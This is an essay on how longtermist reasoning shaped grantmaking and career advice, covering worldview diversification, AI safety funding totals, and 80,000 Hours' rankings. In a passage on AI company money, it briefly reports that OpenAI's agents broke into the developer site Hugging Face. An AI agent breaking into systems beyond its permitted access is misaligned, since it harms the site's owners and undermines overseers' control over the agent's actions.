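Besides practical considerations, he planned to base the size of each pool on three main factors. The first was credence, roughly the probability that the funder would endorse the worldview after long reflection. The second was the total value at stake if the worldview is right. In his example, a worldview with 20% credence whose best opportunities are 1,000 times as good as the alternatives might deserve more than 20% of the money. The third was what he called deals and fairness agreements, the bargains that representatives of the worldviews would have struck with one another, perhaps before they knew much about the world.

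These considerations can lead to very different splits. A funder might have $100 million and 20% credence in a worldview on which money spent on the far future does 10¹⁰ times as much good as money spent on the present. The expected value per dollar is then 0.2 × 10¹⁰ for the far future and 0.8 for the present, a ratio of 2.5 billion to one, so maximising expected value gives the far future the whole budget. Diminishing returns barely change this. If ten times the money always does twice the good, the best split leaves the present less than a thousandth of a cent. Dividing the budget in proportion to credence instead gives the far future $20 million and the present $80 million.

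Suppose representatives of the two sides bargain before either knows whether the century will be dangerous or safe, which are equally likely. The far-future side can do ten times as much good per dollar in a dangerous century as in a safe one, while the present-day side's money does equally well in both. They agree that the far-future side will get $32 million in a dangerous century and $4 million in a safe one. The present-day side now expects $82 million instead of $80 million. The far-future side expects $18 million instead of $20 million, but it gets more in a dangerous century, when each dollar does more good. If $1 million does 1 unit of good in a safe century, that side's expected total rises from (200 + 20) ÷ 2 = 110 units to (320 + 4) ÷ 2 = 162.

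| Rule | Far future | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $100 million | almost nothing |
| Credence | $20 million | $80 million |
| Bargain, if the century is dangerous | $32 million | $68 million |
| Bargain, if the century is safe | $4 million | $96 million |

*Four ways to divide $100 million with 20% credence in a far future worth 10¹⁰ times as much. The terms of the bargain are one possibility among many.*

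The factor of 10¹⁰ affects only the top row. For the far-future side, the bargain depends on how many times more good its money does in a dangerous century than in a safe one, and multiplying both amounts by 10¹⁰ leaves that ratio at ten.

Karnofsky expected to recommend allocating at least 50% of all available capital to the long-termist pools. In 2014 he had given the far-future argument only limited weight, but he now gave it "substantially more", partly because the most thoughtful people he knew in effective altruism tended to favour it. His instincts still ran against it, but he thought the chance was "easily over 10%" that he would eventually come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times as highly as saving present lives alone would justify. He gave a similar probability to civilisation becoming enormous and much safer if it survived the next few centuries. Thorstad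 says the argument needs this kind of drop in risk.

All three considerations favoured giving longtermism a large share. It had the most value at stake. The fairness agreements also supported a large share, because Karnofsky thought that the arrival of transformative AI would make this an unusually good time to influence the future, and that few other philanthropists were trying. Astronomical stakes were therefore an explicit part of the budget decision, as one of three considerations. Karnofsky did not publish weights for them, so readers cannot work out whether the share would have reached half without the stakes. He also noted that the benefits to people now alive could justify some work on catastrophic risks, so a near-termist pool might have taken over some of the AI grants if he had dropped the far-future argument.

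The update set aside about 10% of capital for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky admitted he had no very satisfying argument for this. He felt that less than 1% would clearly be too little and more than 50% clearly too much, and he thought his earlier self would have distrusted a foundation that gave nothing simply to help the poor. Staff were to fill in their own figures and discuss the differences, but Tuna and Moskovitz would make the final decision.

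### Ranking grants without a price per life

Once the money was in separate pools, each grant only had to be more cost-effective than the last dollar spent from its own pool. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms*, a 2025 reference page, puts this bar at about $50 per year of healthy life saved for most of its global health and wellbeing programmes. For work on catastrophic risks, the page lists five tiers instead of a comparable figure, with tier 1 the best and tier 5 the lowest that the organisation would consider funding.

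The ranks came out of an emergency. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, many projects lost a funder and turned to Open Philanthropy, whose own capital had shrunk along with the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how far to raise its funding bar, the minimum expected impact per dollar that a grant must reach. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, described what the staff did next:

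1. Team leaders ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged their lists. If they could make only one of two grants, the one they would choose ranked higher. They included some grants by FTX-linked funders, and sometimes ranked the first million dollars of a grant above the next.
2. They worked out how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5% real return, spending 8% of the starting capital each year exhausts it in about 20 years, and 5.5% in about 50. They assumed that longtermist work would get 30–50% of Open Philanthropy's funding.
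3. They divided the list into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier with what they could afford. They settled on tier 4 and above, plus tier 5 under some conditions.

About 40% of the longtermist money from those 18 months went to grants in tier 4 or better, and about 70% went to grants in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky estimated that 55% of that spending would have passed the new bar.

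He agreed that estimating how much each grant reduced the chance of existential catastrophe per dollar would be better in theory. He had tried this and seen others try, but the results had never convinced him enough to overrule his informal judgement. When a reader asked whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as good as before, he had no answer, and said the difficulty of getting such numbers was a large part of the reason for using ranks.

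The number of future lives did not affect this ranking, because it cancels out when two grants protect the same future. It could affect the bar only by changing the size of the pool. The 30–50% estimate was deliberately cautious, but it was also lower than the "at least 50%" of 2018. Longtermist grants had made up only about 30% of the funding Open Philanthropy had allocated by the end of 2022.

Another reader thought that spreading the money over 20 to 50 years made little sense if powerful AI might arrive much sooner. Open Philanthropy replied that extra capital might be most useful in a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when funders would understand the situation better. It added that even a 10–25% chance of a longer wait was some reason to keep money back.

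### Objections to the pools

Sempere (2023) pointed out in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that a funder with fixed pools can miss chances to do better by all of its own standards. Suppose the health pool and the AI pool each have the same budget every year, and that slightly raising or lowering either budget would change the good it does by about as much per dollar as the last grant did.

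| | Last $1 million on health | Last $1 million on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 300 lives | 10 points of risk reduction |
| Year 2 | 200 lives | 20 points of risk reduction |

The funder acts as if a point were worth about 30 lives in the first year and about 10 in the second. If it moved $1 million from AI to health in the first year and the same amount back in the second, it would save 100 more lives and gain 10 more points.

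Sempere saw that the pools could trade with each other, but thought the exchange rates would be "dangling" because they would depend on who bargained harder. He preferred to estimate how much progress in each area is worth and equalise returns across areas. He thought better estimates would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions, but called the existing estimates for speculative longtermist work very rudimentary.

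He acknowledged that he was criticising a simpler scheme than Open Philanthropy's. The 2018 update already allowed deals between worldviews. It also let each pool save money for later, which solves much of the problem without any trading. In the example, the health pool could spend more in the first year and less in the second, and the AI pool could do the reverse, until each did equally well in both years. But Open Philanthropy also wanted stable budgets so that its specialists and grantees could plan, and stable budgets bring back some of the waste.

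The weights are harder to defend, and even the number of worldviews can affect the split. Karnofsky listed four, by combining the long or short view with the inclusion or exclusion of animals. Equal shares for all four would have given the far future half the money. But he merged the two long-termist worldviews because they recommended nearly the same grants, and equal shares among the remaining three would have given the far future a third. He never proposed equal shares, and called an even split "blunt and unprincipled". He planned to adjust the shares for credence, stakes and bargains, which required several arbitrary choices instead of one, but staff could at least discuss them.

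The main argument for setting separate budgets for the present and the future is that comparing everything on a single scale is arbitrary too, since the scale needs a unit and the choice of unit can decide the result. A funder that ranks everything by expected value is consistent, but it has to accept whatever follows from its least certain estimate.

### The rule in 2026

Worldview diversification is still official policy at Coefficient Giving. *Worldview Diversification*, a page announced around the time the organization changed its name in November 2025, replaces the old list with four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Coefficient Giving now bases the policy mainly on moral pluralism, the idea that there may be no common scale for comparing worldviews, and accepts that it will therefore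 "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

Coefficient Giving generally divides money among worldviews according to how credible or well supported it finds each one, and claims no precise formula. Its current published rule does not present the total value at stake as a reason to give a worldview more money, although the 2018 plan gave astronomical numbers a role. The organisation might choose differently if it came to believe that one worldview overwhelmingly dominates.

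Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, described the practice a little differently in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He wrote that the organisation had historically tried to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas", so that an extra dollar would do about the same good in any fund. That is close to the common scale that the policy rejects. He also wrote that the organisation still faced "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

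The clearest sign of separate pools comes from global health. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving said it was giving more partly because safely managed AI could make the world so rich that poor people would need less help later. It concluded that it should spend "a fixed pot" of health funding faster. A funder with a single budget might have responded to the same forecast by moving the health money to AI safety. Within the health pool, Coefficient Giving did compare grants on one scale. It lowered its bar so that a year of healthy life could cost $100 instead of $50, and tried to bring GiveWell's bar into line with its own. Berger saw the grants to GiveWell's charities as a modest extra form of worldview diversification, while Otis Reid, who leads the global health work, thought the comparison of bars already accounted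 for their advantages.

That September, Coefficient Giving announced that it was expanding both sides at once in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026). In November, Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) attributed the latest increase mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster. These sums don't prove that the rule protected global health funding from AI. Even without the rule, a shortage of staff to find and assess AI grants might have left money for other causes, and GiveWell's charities can absorb large amounts quickly.

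The 10% for straightforward charity no longer looks like a working target. In December 2025 GiveWell reported that its recommendations would probably receive a little over 10% of Coefficient Giving's 2026 spending. But within seven months the commitment rose from $175 million to $1 billion. Outsiders would struggle to calculate the current split between worldviews. According to an exchange in *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, a thread on the EA Forum, Coefficient Giving now lists only selected grants on its funds' pages, and anyone who wants fuller information has to use a separate database.

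## What the grant records show

AI safety had very little money while philosophers were refining the argument from vast future value. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a LessWrong post last updated in January 2025, cites an estimate that total spending on the field was about $9 million in 2017. By another estimate, effective altruists spent about $40 million on it in 2019. One of the larger early gifts was the $10 million that Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

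That growth could have come from donors being persuaded by Bostrom's calculations, getting richer, or becoming worried as they watched AI improve. The same donors' spending on other causes helps to separate these explanations, though not completely.

### Open Philanthropy's AI grants

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That is more than three times the $9 million estimate for the whole field that year, so the estimate must have left out most or all of the grant.

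Open Philanthropy's grants database also lists $3.75 million over three years for MIRI in 2017, and $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in 2019. MIRI was much closer to Bostrom's argument than the other two organisations and got by far the least, but it was also tiny. The Georgetown centre advises policymakers on subjects such as computer chips and China's AI industry, which interest governments that rarely plan more than a decade ahead.

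*An Overview* counts about $336 million for AI safety out of roughly $2.8 billion in Open Philanthropy grants, or 12%. The Chronicle of Philanthropy gives a later total of more than $580 million for AI safety. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, a machine-written reference page, repeats the $336 million next to a newer figure of more than $4 billion for all grants. The share of about 8% implied by those two numbers seems to come from pairing an outdated AI safety figure with an updated total.

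Even for a single year, the total depends on what someone counts as AI safety.

| Year | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million | Grants that *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts as AI safety |
| 2024 | $63.6 million | An estimate in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's own total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
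| 2025 | $351 million | The same categories |
| 2025 | about $400 million | All public grants from two of its funds |
| 2026 | over $1 billion | Its own forecast |

*Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding, under its later name from November 2025.*

Coefficient Giving also reported that its technical AI safety team alone gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Both $46 million and $168 million are therefore correct figures for the organisation's AI safety spending in 2024, depending on the definition used. Under either definition, spending grew two to three and a half times between 2024 and 2025, but comparing the narrower figure for 2024 with the broader one for 2025 would make it appear to grow almost ninefold.

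### The FTX Future Fund and Jaan Tallinn

*An Overview* estimates that the FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. That was about 70% of what Open Philanthropy spent on the field in all of 2023. The grants included $5 million to Ought for the research tool Elicit, $1.5 million to a Cornell professor for theoretical work on alignment, and $250,000 for a survey on when AI would exceed human performance.

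FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Many recipients had to return donations made after 11 August, so *An Overview* leaves those donations out of its estimate. Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that the bankruptcy estate also tried to recover $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco.

New grantmakers fell far short of filling the gap the fund left. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reported that four of them planned to give a total of $8.5–9.7 million in 2023, some of it for other causes, and that it was unclear how much of this was additional money.

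The Future Fund tied its choice of causes to the long-run future more openly than any other large funder, but its $32 million was little more than 1% of known AI safety grants since 2003. Those grants come to about $2.8 billion, including estimates for funders that don't publish their grants. If astronomical-stakes reasoning had a large effect on total funding, most of that effect must have come through donors who also had other reasons.

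Tallinn's funding lasted longer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he mostly funds, gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that it gave AI safety $13.2 million in 2024, about two-thirds of its grants that year. It gave some $35 million across all its causes in 2025 and planned to give $20–40 million in 2026. Tallinn also donates outside the fund. Longterm Wiki, which is not a strong source, puts AI safety at 86% of the $51 million he gave in 2024. If that figure is about right, he comes closer than any other major donor to the concentrated giving that Bostrom's argument supports.

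Some very large gifts barely appear in these totals. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, almost twice the total of the Open Philanthropy AI grants in *An Overview*, which leaves the gift off its chart. The value of such a gift depends heavily on when the charity sells the cryptocurrency. One estimate on the *Overview* page assumed that the institute could sell it for about $300 million and would spend the money over ten years.

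### How much money there is in 2026

By August 2026 the field had several large funders, although the forecasts for most of them were rough.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Twice the rise in its website's running total from January to June |
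| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A guess from $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give $1 billion across all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | The middle of its planned range |

The 2025 column adds up to $525 million and the 2026 column to $1.73 billion, but neither is a reliable total for the field. The $400 million for Coefficient Giving counts only public grants from two of its funds. One of those, the GCR Opportunities Fund, also covers other global catastrophic risks. Some money may be counted twice, because one grantmaker can fund another. The Longview forecast assumes that the second half of the year will match the first.

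The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI. Its "AI resilience" work covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and the effects of AI on young people. At least the last of these concerns people alive today. If the forecast is right, the foundation will become one of the largest AI safety funders in its first year of giving, though it has said little about the far future.

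Fortune (2025) reported that one critic, the tech culture scholar Nirit Weiss-Blatt, had traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a few donors. She named Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI was "manufactured".

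By October 2026, Weiss-Blatt's total had reached $2.879 billion. That is close to the $2.8 billion in known grants, but it includes projections as well as money already given. In a year when five funders may give $1.7 billion, a few months of expected grants can add hundreds of millions of dollars. Her total may be a fair measure of how much money a small group of donors can bring to a policy debate, but it can't show whether they were thinking of 10¹⁶ future people or of the people close to them.

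### What a funder ruled by the argument would do

*Historical EA funding data* found $2.6 billion in grants across the effective altruism movement between 2012 and 2022, of which about 63% went to global health. If astronomical-stakes reasoning alone had decided how the movement spent its money, nearly all of it would have gone to reducing existential risk.

Open Philanthropy's 12% for AI safety is also far from nearly everything, even with some pandemic prevention money added. The share has risen since then. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion, including $351 million for AI and $65 million for biosecurity, so these two areas received about 40% at most. The rest went to causes including global health, farm animals, scientific research and economic growth.

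Coefficient Giving expects its AI funding to exceed $1 billion in 2026. By September, it had also committed over $150 million to biosecurity and promised $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. On those figures, catastrophic risks account for only a little over half of the funding, and their share would be smaller if farm animal welfare and other causes were included. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion this year. That is less than the sum of these figures, probably because some are commitments that it will pay over several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three.

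The largest grant in the organisation's history was for bednets. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August that it and GiveWell were giving $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, $212 million of it from Coefficient Giving. The money will buy about 90 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where roughly one in 12 children dies before age five. Without the grant, 10 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no funding for the 2027–2029 campaigns. GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death averted (*Against Malaria Foundation*, 2026).

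Under Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the number of future people, AI safety spending saves the equivalent of 100 lives per $100. At that rate, the $212 million Coefficient Giving spent on nets would have saved the equivalent of 212 million lives instead of about 51,000. Someone who acted on even this estimate would see the nets as a terrible mistake. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million, for a new organisation called Resolution, where Geoffrey Irving will lead alignment research.

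Perhaps the organisation ran out of good AI grants. Its staff struggled to find and assess enough of them. Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending, and that a search for missed opportunities had turned up surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that only 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year.

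A shortage of staff explains why the grants for AI weren't larger, but not why $212 million went to nets. A funder concerned only with existential risk could have saved that money until it found a better use for it in AI. Saving is less attractive if transformative AI is a few years away, but on the cautious estimate, even a small chance of a good use later would be worth more than spending the money on nets.

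So the astronomical-stakes argument did not determine the whole portfolio, but it could still have determined the long-termist pool of the 2018 budget plan. We can't infer from bednet grants in the health pool why the long-termist pool exists or how big it would be without Bostrom. Spending 86% of a portfolio on AI safety doesn't prove that the donor cares about the far future either. A donor who gave no thought to anyone born after 2050, but who thought AI was by far the greatest danger before then, might choose the same grants. At $4,100 per life saved by nets, that donor could justify the AI grants if each $1 billion lowered the chance of everyone dying by about one in 33,000.

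### Why the totals rise and fall

Bostrom published his estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives in 2013, and it hasn't grown since, so it cannot by itself explain why Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled in 2025 and may triple in 2026. Such an estimate can make a funder more sensitive to other changes, such as better evidence that AI is dangerous, but we would have to identify those changes to explain the growth.

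Changes in wealth may explain some of the growth in AI funding. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by half in the 2022 downturn, then recovered half the loss, which left them at about 75% of their peak. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving said that Good Ventures' assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023, which would put them about 12% above that peak. The 50% rise could account for much of the growth in the foundation's overall giving, but AI commitments more than doubled between 2024 and 2025 alone.

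Forecasts also changed. Coefficient Giving says its AI work is urgent mainly because transformative AI could arrive within a few years and a wave of new donors might appear. It does not mention the size of the future population in either reason. It wants safety organisations to start growing now because they need time to hire and plan before they can use more money.

Funding has swung most in global health, where Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations almost sixfold. The organisation was also making its largest ever AI grants at the time, so growth rates alone don't show that it was losing interest in the far future.

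The better explanation is how much grants within each area differ in cost-effectiveness. Suppose a funder has 100 health grants that each do between 10 and 11 units of good per dollar, and 100 AI grants that each do between 5 and 50. If the funder raises its funding bar from 10 to 10.5, it cuts about half of the health grants but only one or two of the AI grants. If it later lowers the bar, most of the new money goes to health. Coefficient Giving says its support for GiveWell's recommendations changes more with the bar than its other grants do, partly because GiveWell has many other donors.

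The same mechanism worked in reverse after 2022. Open Philanthropy gave $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2021, up from $100 million the year before, and tentatively planned to give $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023. *EA Funds*, an analysis of grants from the movement's public funds, reports that those plans fell through, partly because of FTX's collapse. Open Philanthropy said that losing assets should reduce its health giving more than its work on catastrophic risk, because its health grants varied less in cost-effectiveness than its catastrophic risk grants.

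One reader of the 2025 update to *Historical EA funding data* pointed out that the fall in the movement's grants since 2022 seemed to come entirely from global health, while other causes were stable or growing. Another thought the data might be missing $155 million of GiveWell's grants, which could change that pattern. Either way, a shift towards AI in a bad year for the stock market doesn't show that anyone had become more longtermist. The totals also can't show whether concern for the far future affected how highly the funder rated its AI grants.

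Governments and companies also pay for AI safety. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year. *An Overview* estimates that four AI companies were contributing a total of about $32 million a year through their own safety teams. Both governments and companies have ordinary reasons to spend this money, since governments answer to voters and companies want products that work, though some officials and executives may also have read Bostrom.

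Dollar totals may also hide the argument's most important effect. Berger told Smith that Open Philanthropy first became interested in AI because it was "a low probability, but a really big outcome", when other people found the subject weird. The $9 million from the first year is a small part of the total for 2017 to 2026. But if concern about enormous stakes persuaded a few donors to pay for the first researchers, and those researchers then made the field credible to everyone else, the argument could have mattered a great deal even if it directed very little money.

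### Money from the AI companies

Much of the next round of funding may come from people who became rich by building AI. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and Fortune reported that month that each of its seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the planned share listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that each year would come to about $37 billion, which Berger rounded to $40 billion and compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate of roughly $300 billion over the next several years, and put all American charitable giving in 2025 at $617.2 billion.

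None of this money is certain, and no one knows how much would go to AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that the $40 billion is a projection that depends on both listings. She also points out that outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies will, awkwardly, rely on money that rises and falls with those companies' value. Redwood Research, for example, helped to investigate OpenAI's agents after they broke into the developer site Hugging Face. A crash in AI shares could cut the budgets of such groups for reasons unrelated to the risk or to anyone's moral views.

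Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicts that many of the new donors will use advisers such as Coefficient Giving and Longview. If so, the allocation rules of a few organisations will matter even more. But some AI staff already give to causes unrelated to existential risk. Fortune described a campaign by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for farm animal charities, promoted partly through dinners at AI companies. His initial offer to match $250,000 in donations ran out in less than two days, and the campaign raised $2.3 million.

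People disagree about what the new donors should do. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* introduced a July 2026 discussion between Berger and Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who studies philanthropy's role in democracy. The magazine asked whether Silicon Valley is good at turning wealth into good outcomes, and whether there are enough capable people to use the money. According to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argued that AI safety should diversify its funding and its approach before the money arrives.

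In October, Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) presented a more ambitious plan. MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed why donors might buy AI labour during an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast AI progress, and why rich people should consider letting others direct much of their giving. They also discussed problems besides AI takeover that humanity would have to solve to reach the best possible futures. Donors who care only about people alive today have good reason to pay Redwood to investigate rogue agents, but much less reason to pay for improvements to a civilisation that may flourish long after those people have died. Grants for such improvements would therefore be better evidence of longtermism than any total for AI safety.

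## Career advice and the routes people took into the field

Coefficient Giving can spend $1 billion on AI safety only if enough people want to do the work. Many people already in the field took advice from 80,000 Hours, which has ranked AI as its most pressing problem since 2016. The organisation explains its rankings in more detail than most donors explain their grants, and it has described how its list would change if it stopped caring about future generations.

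### From global health to extinction risk

80,000 Hours started with global poverty. *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) traces its founding to a chart Toby Ord showed Todd, ranking health treatments by how much illness they prevented per dollar. The best ones, such as childhood vaccinations, did about 60 times as much good as the median treatment. Correcting errors in the data lowered the top result, but the best treatments stayed well ahead. Todd estimates that resources go about 20 times further among the world's poorest people than in a rich country, and perhaps five times further again if they pay for the best treatments. On these estimates, a career in global health could do around 100 times as much good as one spent on social problems in a rich country.

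In its early years, 80,000 Hours was best known for recommending "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job mainly to donate part of the salary. Todd puts the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,000, so a banker who gave away $60,000 a year could save 20 children a year without knowing anything about medicine. The case for this advice did not depend on future generations.

The staff then looked for problems that were even larger and more neglected. They considered factory farming and then, after meeting researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the long-run future. Todd uses deliberately simple numbers here. If the Earth stays habitable for another 100 million years, with one new generation each century, a million generations are still to come. He compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second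 war is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but far worse if future generations count too, because none of them will ever live.

Concern for future generations helped lead 80,000 Hours to focus on extinction risks. It first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014 and put AI at the top of its list in 2016. AI's place among these risks came from judgements about technology. By then, an AI system had mastered Go much sooner than expected, and many researchers were predicting human-level AI within their lifetimes.

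An older version of the 80,000 Hours career guide turned the same thinking into practical advice, telling readers to look for a problem that other people miss, perhaps because it affects future generations or is "a low-probability event, which might be getting overlooked".

### How the scores work

The ranking method comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which develops an approach first created by Open Philanthropy. It scores each problem on three questions:

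- **Scale:** how much better would the world be if we solved it?
- **Neglectedness:** how few people and dollars does it already have?
- **Solvability:** how much of it would we solve by doubling those resources?

Multiplying the answers gives the good that one more person or dollar would do. Since the answers can differ by factors of thousands, 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where every two points mean a factor of ten, and adds the scores. In 2017, it replaced an earlier qualitative score for solvability with the doubling test.

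The framework takes "a longtermist perspective" and scores a problem's scale by what matters most to future generations. It gives 14 points both to a 1% reduction in extinction risk and to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. It also includes the argument that society undervalues future people, so problems that affect them are likely to be neglected.

That exchange rate is modest compared with Bostrom's. A billion healthy years annually comes to 100 billion over a century, or about 1.4 billion lives of 70 years. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would be worth 10¹⁴ lives, about 70,000 times as many. 80,000 Hours says its rates are judgement calls it cannot fully explain and warns that they are out of date.

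Here is how two invented problems would score:

| | A disease in poor countries | An extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 10 (costs 10 million healthy years a year) | 14 (solving it cuts extinction risk by 1 percentage point) |
| Neglectedness | 4 ($1 billion a year) | 8 ($10 million a year) |
| Solvability | 6 (doubling the money solves 10%) | 4 (doubling the money solves 1%) |
| Total | 20 | 26 |

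The extinction risk leads by six points, so an extra person working on it does 1,000 times as much good as one working on the disease. If we count only people alive today and assume they have 40 years left on average, they would lose 400 million healthy years to the disease over that time. In an extinction, 8 billion people would lose 40 years each, and one per cent of that total is 3.2 billion years. The extinction risk is then 8 times as large as the disease instead of 100 times, and its overall lead falls from 1,000 times to 80 times.

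The lead also changes as the field grows and as people revise their estimates of the danger.

| Spending on the extinction risk | Cut in extinction risk from solving it | Lead, counting future generations | Lead, counting only people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million a year | 1 point | 1,000 times | 80 times |
| $1 billion a year | 1 point | 10 times | 0.8 times |
| $1 billion a year | 10 points | 100 times | 8 times |

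The top row uses roughly what was spent on AI safety in 2017, and the lower rows are closer to current spending. In the middle row, extinction risk ranks first only if future generations count. In the bottom row it ranks first either way, because a tenfold higher estimate of the risk partly offsets the hundredfold drop in neglectedness. As AI safety attracts more money, the case for ranking it first therefore depends on a higher estimate of the risk or more concern for future people.

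According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours scored ten areas in 2016 and rated AI risk over a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, which came last. Readers who disagreed with its assumptions could change them in an online quiz.

80,000 Hours treats a gap of four points or more between these scores as fairly reliable and a gap of three or less as a close call. It doubts that any problem is 10,000 times as pressing as another, even when the scores imply it. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that the method gives too much weight to how few people work on a problem. In the first table, neglectedness gives the extinction risk a hundredfold advantage, as much as scale does.

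In the forum thread *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, an employee explained that one person's views had an outsized influence on the organisation's lists, and that this person started from the previous list. The organisation had two research staff at the time. With so few people to re-examine old conclusions, a ranking first based on concern for future generations could last well after other reasons had become more important.

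Career advice also took account of things other than the number of future people. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) moved factory farming into the group of top problems and climate change out. The rankings still defined scale as improving lives "over the long run", but an adviser who cared only about how many people will ever live would have little reason to move factory farming up the list.

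### The decision to focus on AGI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would put its new effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go well. Its staff thought AGI was plausible by 2030 because of the growing resources going into AI and the speed of recent progress. Most of them would have predicted a much later date five years earlier. They considered the risks large and the work on them limited, and they wanted to act before laws and norms were in place.

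The existing articles and podcasts would stay online, although those on subjects other than AI might become less prominent. The job board would keep listing roles outside AI but be more selective about them. The organisation went ahead with publishing an edition of its career guide, partly because it had a book deal and the text was nearly ready.

It would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, and less to build the effective altruism movement. Staff would choose topics by asking how much the work would help AI go better, so pandemic prevention could still qualify where AI made engineered diseases more likely. Readers with other interests could turn to Probably Good, which advises on a wider range of problems, or Animal Advocacy Careers.

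A forum user called Rocky found the new direction valuable but wanted 80,000 Hours to launch it under a separate name, because newer and smaller groups could not quickly replace a career adviser that had spent thirteen years building trust and search-engine traffic. Rocky also thought the change might be a mistake even if AGI was five years away. Rocky argued that experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics would need to do their best work in those years, whether or not they believed the forecast, and that if a catastrophe was close, people should still try to reduce suffering in the time that remained.

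A staff member replied that a separate website was still possible, but that 80,000 Hours first had to decide how to use its existing staff and site. The site did not reflect how urgent the staff thought AI was. The staff member admitted that a narrower focus might drive away the traditional audience and might even reduce the organisation's impact on AI, but said a broad site would miss people who might come for AI alone. Another commenter thought 80,000 Hours had moved to a "small tent" of longtermism and catastrophic risk years earlier, and was now moving to a "very small" one.

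The timing suggests that AGI forecasts drove the shift, since the staff's expectations about when AGI would arrive had changed a great deal, while estimates of how many people could live in the future had not.

The current rankings page from 80,000 Hours is more direct about which beliefs matter. It lists four that are both important and controversial:

- AGI could arrive very soon and have lasting effects.
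- Existential and catastrophic risks deserve priority because of their extreme scale.
- All future generations matter, and some problems affect them.
- A problem can be worth working on even if it is very uncertain whether the work will help.

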